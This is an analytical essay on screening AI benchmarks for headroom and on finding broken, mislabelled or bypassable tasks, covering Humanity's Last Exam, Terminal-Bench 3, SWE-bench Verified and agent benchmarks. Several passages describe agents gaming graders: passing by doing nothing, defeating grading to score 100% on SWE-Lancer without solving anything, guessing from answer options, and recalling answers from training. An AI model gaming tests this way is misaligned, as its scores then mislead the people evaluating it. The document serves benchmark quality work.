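The case for screening is that one model's failures help predict another's. The Taiwanese filter made each later evaluation 36% cheaper and preserved the ranking almost perfectly. Huang and colleagues say such curation does not distort results, provided that the designer tests it on held-out models.

Designers screen tasks to leave room for improvement, so a benchmark works as intended when newer models score higher on it. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, models already scored over 90% on MMLU, an older knowledge test, which left little room to measure later progress.

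A leaderboard that includes both screening models and held-out ones is biased against the screening models, and readers may mistake this bias for a difference in ability. The kept questions may also be worse than the discarded ones. Five people had labelled each question in MNLI and SNLI, and Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters selected questions on which those people agreed less. They couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering with several models might be fairer to each of them, but it wouldn't solve this problem, which occurred with every filter.

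If screening is repeated, Ovcharov expects each round to remove the questions that best separate models, but nobody has tested this over several rounds.

On this evidence, a lenient screen is a reasonable way to save money and still rank models not used in the screening. A strict screen is worthwhile when the designer needs headroom, but the low scores it produces measure the screening models at one date and are poor evidence about models in general, especially stronger ones.

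### Humanity's Last Exam after its launch

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a good long-term example because its designers used a strict screen and many others have since tested models on it. The screening models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished benchmark.

At first the questions were about as hard for other models. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard dated 1 April 2025, lists a score of 8.6% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that wasn't in the screening panel. Llama 3.2 90B (5.5%) and an early Gemini 2.0 Flash (4.9%) scored higher than GPT-4o (2.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%), perhaps because those last two were used for screening. But the differences are small, and the leaderboard leaves out questions with images. The best score on it was already 18.6%.

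Scores then rose quickly. Stanford's AIMS Lab has collected question-by-question results on the benchmark by Phan and colleagues, mostly for models from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score of any single model, 45.7%, although the collection is incomplete and the models didn't all answer the same questions. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed developers' figures of 41.4% for GPT-5.5, 49.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 59.0% for Claude Mythos 5, all without tools. According to Vellum, Anthropic reported 60.9% without tools for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

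| Date | Model | Score without tools | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1, a screening model | 8.0% | All |
| April 2025 | Best on Scale AI's leaderboard | 18.6% | Text only |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | All |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | All |

The test set-up affects these scores considerably. Tools such as web search raised GPT-5.5's score by 11 points and Mythos 5's by 5.5. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often mix scores from the full benchmark with scores from its text-only part. Refusals also affect scores. In *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions. In Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses 2,158 text-only questions, the same model scored 55.5% with an older Claude model as a fallback.

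Models have less room to improve than a score of 61% suggests, because some reference answers are wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a corrected version in which experts revised 1,143 questions. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on that version. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports faulty reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions.

The claim that frontier models fail these questions therefore held for only a few months, but the benchmark kept separating models for much longer. In April 2026, *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) still described it as "unsaturated", and in June the scores of GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 were still nearly 18 points apart. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original benchmark among its legacy evaluations.

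### Newer models on CentaurEval

CentaurEval has no comparable record. Its published results cover only models available in mid-2025. Luo and colleagues present it as a framework for tracking a moving frontier, but no paper seems to have reported scores for newer models.

Scores would probably be much higher today, since newer models may handle the tasks' long or confusing documents better. In R&D World's table, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all score above 80% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another test of agents on practical computer work. But that is a different benchmark, and only a new run would show how much scores on these tasks have changed. Running one new model once on all 450 tasks would cost about $1,700, at the earlier estimate of $3.70 per attempt.

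### Keeping a screened benchmark useful

The easiest remedy is to date the claim, because "frontier models can't solve these tasks" becomes false as soon as one does. A benchmark paper could instead say, "In mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, working in GitHub Copilot, each solved fewer than 1% of these tasks in one attempt", which will always be true. Publishing each model's result on each task also lets others select a harder subset without starting again. Huang and colleagues published such results, along with the date and membership of their pool.

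A designer can also run a new panel on fresh instances of the same templates and publish the scores without removing any tasks. This keeps old and new scores comparable and shows how quickly models are improving. The new scores also avoid the distortion caused by selecting tasks by their results. However, models will eventually score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure further improvement.

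Re-screening restores headroom by dropping the templates that new models solve, but it leaves a smaller and possibly worse benchmark. Suppose a new model often solves 27 of 45 templates, and two of the other 18 are broken. Dropping the 27 raises the share of broken templates from 4% to 11%. The new model also becomes a screening model, so its score on the remaining templates is no longer a fair measure of its ability. The designer would have to add new templates and check the old ones again.

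A designer could combine these approaches, for example by re-screening once a year but permanently keeping ten of the original templates, whatever the results, so that scores from different years are partly based on the same templates. Leaving one strong model out of every screening panel would also help. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with the models that filtered it, and a strong held-out model would provide a fairer measure.

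## When every model fails, is the task hard, broken or passable by a trick?

A strict screen removes most of the sound tasks and keeps nearly all of the broken ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are broken so badly that no model ever passes them. If 10% of the 950 sound tasks survive the screen, the benchmark will contain 95 sound tasks and 50 broken ones, so the broken share will rise from 5% to about a third.

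If b is the share of candidates that are broken and s is the share of sound candidates that survive, the broken share of the benchmark is

b / (b + (1 − b)s).

| Sound tasks that survive | 1% of candidates broken | 5% broken | 10% broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% | 36% |
| 10% | 9% | 34% | 53% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 69% |
| 2% | 34% | 72% | 85% |

When few of the tasks that survive screening are broken, a designer who halves the number of sound ones nearly doubles the share that are broken. Better models also raise this share, because they solve more of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones.

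The formula assumes that every broken task survives, but many defects, such as a vague instruction, only lower the pass rate. If 40% of the broken tasks survived, 20 of the benchmark's 115 tasks, or 17%, would be broken.

The same concentration reduces the work of finding broken tasks, since the designer has to check only the 145 survivors instead of all 1,000 candidates. A check that catches 80% of the broken survivors would leave 105 tasks, 10 of them broken.

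### An audit of 125 unsolved tasks

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues investigated the zero pass rates in the production record of Terminal-Bench 3. The record covers 1,081 submissions, including many that the maintainers rejected, and has scores for 639 tasks. It includes 21,219 ordinary attempts by agents, 1,605 reference runs and 1,309 empty runs. In another 4,668 attempts, agents were asked to pass by any available route so that the maintainers could see what the grader would accept.

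No agent honestly passed 125 of the 639 tasks, where an honest pass means success in an ordinary attempt. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues sorted these 125 with a series of rules, giving each task the first label that fitted:

| Label | Rule | Tasks | What the maintainer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken reference | The author's own solution fails | 14 | Repair the solution, grader or files |
| Infrastructure-limited | At least half of the ordinary failures come from the infrastructure | 8 | Fix the environment and run again |
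| Passable only by a bypass | There is firm evidence that an agent can defeat the grader | 4 | Redesign or remove the task |
| Certified unsolved | The reference solution passes every recorded run | 78 | Keep the task |
| Uncertified | None of the above | 21 | Collect more evidence |

The audit found a specific fault in 26 of the 125 tasks that every model scored zero on (21%). Another 21 tasks have no successful reference run on record, but there isn't enough evidence to call them broken. The zeros on these 47 tasks (38%) don't support the conclusion that the tasks are hard.

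Tasks can have a zero pass rate for different reasons. Agents failed iron-codex in all 33 attempts, although its reference solution worked and the infrastructure caused few of the failures. They produced a median of about 275,000 output tokens per failed attempt, so they were evidently working at length. Agents also failed pipeline-tied-weights in all 18 attempts, but each attempt ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

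### How far to trust the 78

A certified task has a solution that the grader accepts, and the audit found no other obvious reason for the failures. Certification doesn't prove that the task is hard in the way its author intended. The agents may have spent most of their time installing software, for example, and never reached the difficult part. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ask separately whether the intended difficulty caused the failures, and leave the question open where the records don't show what went wrong.

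For 53 of the 78 tasks, the evidence includes only one reference run. A single success is weak evidence that the reference solution works reliably, because some tasks depend on timing, random numbers or a network connection. The exact binomial method used earlier for pass rates also gives a lower bound on reliability:

| Reference runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on the reference solution's pass rate |
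|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

An unreliable grader rejects correct work by models as well as reference solutions. If it rejects half of all correct submissions at random, a model that solves 10% of instances will have a pass rate of 5%. Reference runs need no AI model, so repeating them costs little.

When a task is a template, the designer should run the reference solution on every instance used in the screen. If a tenth of the instances are broken, running it on one instance has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and running it on 20 has an 88% chance.

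The task labels are fairly stable. Moving the infrastructure threshold to nearby values changed the labels of one to three tasks, and all 12 labels that the researchers tried to overturn held up. Decisions about individual attempts were less certain. The majority vote of an automatic panel of judges matched the hand-assigned label on 41 of the 53 contested attempts.

### Pass rates of rejected tasks

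The maintainers had closed 555 submissions without accepting them. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a language model to read each review discussion and pick the main reason for rejection. The average honest pass rates were as follows:

| Main reason for rejection | Average honest pass rate |
|---|---|
| Not difficult enough | 64% |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
| Grader open to bypass | 41% |
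| Broken or unpredictable | 18% |
| Ambiguous or underspecified | 17% |
| Grader fitted too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

Pass rates clearly separate easy tasks from the rest, but they barely help distinguish ambiguous tasks from broken ones. Both kinds have pass rates in the range where a designer would expect to find genuinely hard tasks. Of the 349 rejected submissions that agents had attempted, about 42% had a pass rate of 20% or less.

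A strict screen would probably remove many of the tasks whose graders can be bypassed, since agents passed these fairly often. It would miss those where no screening model had found the bypass. These averages are also limited because one model read each submission once and gave it only one main reason, even if it had several faults.

The number of output tokens used in successful runs could also help where pass rates don't. Among 346 tasks that agents had passed at least once, the successful run with the fewest output tokens used a median of 24,829 on the harder tasks and 12,388 on the more tractable ones. This measure is unavailable for a task that no agent has passed, and it partly reflects how wordy each model is.

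The other is an experiment with hints, which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose but have not run. The designer would keep the model and the rest of the set-up fixed and give the agent a little more information each time. If one small fact turned failure into success, the original description may have left out something the solver needed. If the agent still failed after substantial guidance, there would be stronger evidence that the task is hard.

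### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A question with a fixed answer is most often broken because the answer key is wrong. Models that answer correctly are then marked wrong, so the screen keeps the question.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and independent experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For 29% of the questions, it found peer-reviewed evidence that directly contradicted the official answer. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that there were 321 questions, that the literature supported about half of the answers, and that about a fifth depended on interpretation.

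One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it would be solid at ordinary temperatures, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered radon, the rarest natural noble gas, would have been marked wrong.

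FutureHouse blames the incentives. Writers could win prize money only with questions that the models failed, and reviewers did not have to verify a question's full justification if this would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse thinks this led to many trick questions whose complications confused even their writers and reviewers.

This is plausible because the filter rejected most of what writers submitted. It recorded roughly 70,000 attempts, and 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those got through, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. This is only an illustration, because a writer could submit the same question more than once and the reviewers later removed many questions. But the writers need not have been especially careless to produce an error rate like the one FutureHouse found.

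Phan and colleagues replied with their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, which they consider normal for tests at this level. (Their more general review gave 15.4%.) They calculated that the rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which is close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how many experts have to object. A lone objector may be wrong, so 25% probably overestimates the share of wrong answers, but even 18% is large enough to affect scores. The organisers have also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark that they can correct over time.

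### What changed when experts corrected the questions

*HLE-Verified* covers all 2,500 questions. Experts first checked each question and its official answer, using eight attempts by several strong models as supporting evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. When a faulty question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and a final group of experts settled the wording, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because checking them would require rare expertise or an unstated assumption.

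Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so fewer than 1,143 answers were wrong. We can estimate the share of text-only questions whose problem or answer the experts changed from the published scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on those questions and 10 points on all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 10/38, or 26%, of text-only questions. The same calculation gives 24% to 26% for five of the other six models in the table and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

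The seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the changed questions before the corrections, and between 43% and 52% after. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. If the same model plays both parts, it should accept every proposal, so the acceptance rate should be exactly 1. A model that gave this answer would have been marked wrong, because the official answer was "less than 1". The question's author had in mind small numerical differences between the low-level routines that run on a graphics chip.

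The corrected questions may now favor the models somewhat. The experts saw the models' answers while deciding what to revise, and a revision that clarifies a question can also make it easier. Still, the models' stated confidence supports the corrections. Calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 on the changed questions. Before the corrections, many of the model's confident answers had apparently been right but marked wrong.

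*The Answer Is Not the Argument* found 16 faulty answers among 99 physics questions, so errors are not confined to biology and chemistry. But nobody has published the error rate among questions that the models solved before the benchmark's release. Without that rate, we can't tell how much the screen raised the share of errors and how common they already were in the submissions.

### When the tests reject correct programs

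SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real software project and a description of a bug, then runs hidden tests on the agent's fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 made it into the benchmark. By early 2026 the best score had stalled at around 80%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

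- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow. They required details of implementation that the description did not mention. One set of tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, tried to load a function called get_annotation. A correct fix that used any other name would fail.
- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One task came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covered one of the bugs, but the tests covered all three.
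- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark, but 59% of the problems on which o3 struggled. The invented example at the start of this section shows the same concentration, although here the easier tasks dropped out because models had learned to solve them. The share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark could be higher than 16%, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. OpenAI has an interest in finding fault with tasks its models fail, but the examples it published are easy to check.

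A reference run would have caught almost none of these faults. The tests came from the same code change as the reference solution, so that solution uses the function name the tests expect and includes all the extra features they check. A successful reference run shows only that the grader accepts one solution. To find out whether it accepts other correct solutions, someone has to write one without seeing the reference.

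A task may be unfair even if another model passes it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes or descriptions from memory.

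### Finding wrong answers from the pattern of results

Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones to check first. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) look for questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Some ask for the best of several responses to a prompt, and others are multiple-choice tests in mathematics and science.

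Their statistical model adds two numbers to the formula for ability and difficulty given earlier:

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − β)).

Here c is the pass rate of a very weak model, which may be guessing, and d is the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong one. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the official answer is wrong, strong models won't give it, and d will be close to 0.

For a two-option question with c = 0.5, a = 2 and β = 0, the pass rate rises from 56% for a model with ability −1 to 94% for a model with ability 1 if the key is correct, but falls from 44% to 6% if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag it if the fit with d at 0 explains the results better.

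Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels. The method flagged 874 questions in all, and 81% of them had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the official answer worked nearly as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 mislabelled. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after reading arguments from models on both sides, so these figures depend on the judgement of another strong model.

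Many of the errors came from mechanical labeling rules, such as marking a response as better because it met a formatting requirement. Others came from older datasets that designers had copied without checking.

The method is less useful after a strict screen. It relies on differences between weak and strong models, and there are none if every model fails. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 questions on which all the generative models gave the same answer. (If that shared answer is wrong, that is a reason to check the answer key.) The method also needs many models. Its precision on the 100 most suspicious questions fell from 98% to 90% with 29 models, and to 71% with seven.

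A designer who uses this approach should therefore keep the results for the whole pool and also run some weaker models. If a weak model passes a template several times while the strong ones fail, that is a good reason to check the grader.

Even a clear pattern doesn't prove that the labeled answer is wrong. On some hard questions, weak models guess at random while strong ones all make the same plausible mistake. This may be why the method flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had checked carefully. Land and Bikel recommend using the results to choose questions for human review, not to change labels automatically.

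They also found that success on faulty questions can be a warning sign. One model trained to rate responses agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in the preference tests, while similar models agreed with about 38%. The first model may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it to those benchmarks. GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible coding problems is a similar case.

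### When doing nothing passes

Some tasks have the opposite fault. Strong models fail them, but a program with no ability can pass. The screen keeps such a task because the screening models tried to solve it and failed.

A designer can test for this with three simple methods:

- An empty run submits nothing to the grader.
- A do-nothing agent takes part in the task but takes no action, so that everything stays as it was at the start.
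- A constant answer gives the same response to every instance, such as "0", "no" or option A.

The airline tasks in τ-bench show why the first two matter. Zhu and colleagues explain that the grader counts an impossible request as handled correctly if the airline's database has not changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes, as does one that reads the rules and refuses. The retail tasks have the same fault, but only 6% of them are impossible, compared with 38% of the airline tasks.

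One remedy is to pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one and require the agent to handle both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then fail every pair.

A program that always returns the same answer can pass if that answer is correct too often. Suppose a template asks how many bookings in a file are duplicates, and the correct answer is 0 for 30% of its instances. A program that always returns 0 would pass 30% of the time. A strong model that reads the files but mistakes repeat customers for duplicates could fail all 20 instances it is tested on, and the template would enter the benchmark as hard. If the grader instead requires each submission to be correct on five independently generated files, the constant program passes only 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, of the time.

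Guessing from the answer options, as GPT-5.6 did on the Ukrainian law exam, is a more sophisticated version of the same fault.

The pass-rate limit should be stricter for trivial methods than for the screening models. Trivial methods take almost no compute, so a designer can try them on hundreds of instances. If a trivial method passes none of 299 instances, the 95% upper bound on its pass rate is 1%.

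### Faults in widely used agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues developed a checklist from 17 agent benchmarks and applied it to ten of them. Under the checklist, an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success only if the agent has completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults under the first requirement, and seven had faults under the second.

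| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Grader accepts an agent that does nothing | Up to 38 points too high |
| WebArena | Grader accepts irrelevant extra text, and empty replies where the right answer is "N/A" | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
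| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The fault in OSWorld lowers scores instead of raising them. Thirteen of its 46 browser tasks stopped working when websites changed their layout or addresses, and a screen run today would count them as very hard. Because a task can pass every check at release and break later, designers should repeat the reference runs whenever they test new models.

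Some graders also let an agent interfere with the grading. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming work, without solving anything. The general remedies are to keep the tests and answers where the agent can't reach them, and to grade the finished work in a separate environment. A designer can also ask an agent to pass by any means, as in Terminal-Bench 3, and then inspect its submission as well as its score.

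The checklist also advises designers to look for odd patterns in early trials. Tasks may be impossible if agents keep failing ones that should be easy, and there may be a shortcut if agents succeed only on the tasks that should be hardest. Zhu and colleagues found one such fault in CVE-Bench, a test of computer security skills, because agents passed one part suspiciously often. Fixing the fault lowered success rates by 10%.

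### Which checks to run

An independent human solution is the most informative check, and usually the most expensive. The solver should have the same materials as the model and should not see the author's solution. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning, eight chemists answered 600 questions before seeing the research papers behind them. They chose the official answer 73% of the time on average, and the best chemist reached 80%. One chemist scored 94% within his own specialty, so some disagreements probably came from gaps in the chemists' knowledge rather than bad questions. One expert's failure is therefore weak evidence that a task is faulty, unless the task is in that expert's own field.

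Using more solvers also makes it easier to detect a test that is too narrow. If the test rejects 90% of correct programs, one independent solution will probably expose it. If it rejects only 30%, one solution has a 30% chance of exposing it, and three independent solutions have a 66% chance.

It makes sense to start with the checks that can run automatically on every instance, which are reference runs, empty runs and constant answers. People can then concentrate on the templates that pass these checks. In CentaurEval, for example, 42 of the 45 templates had no passes from any model in the screen, so the evidence that they can be solved comes mainly from the experts who implemented some of the instances.

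| Check | What a good result proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run: the author's solution passes | The grader accepts at least one solution in this environment | The answer key may be wrong, or the grader may reject other correct solutions |
| Independent human solution: someone else passes without seeing the author's | The instructions are sufficient for at least one other person, and the grader accepts that person's work | The grader may reject less common solutions or accept wrong ones |
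| Empty run: submitting nothing, or taking no action, fails | The grader does not reward inaction | Other trivial methods or a bypass may work |
| Constant answer: the commonest fixed answers fail on nearly all instances | The template does not have one answer that is usually right | Clues in the wording or the options may give the answer away |
| Transcript review: the models reached the intended difficulty and failed there | The failures examined did not come from a crash, a missing file or an unreadable answer | The reader may overlook a wrong key, and other models may fail for other reasons |
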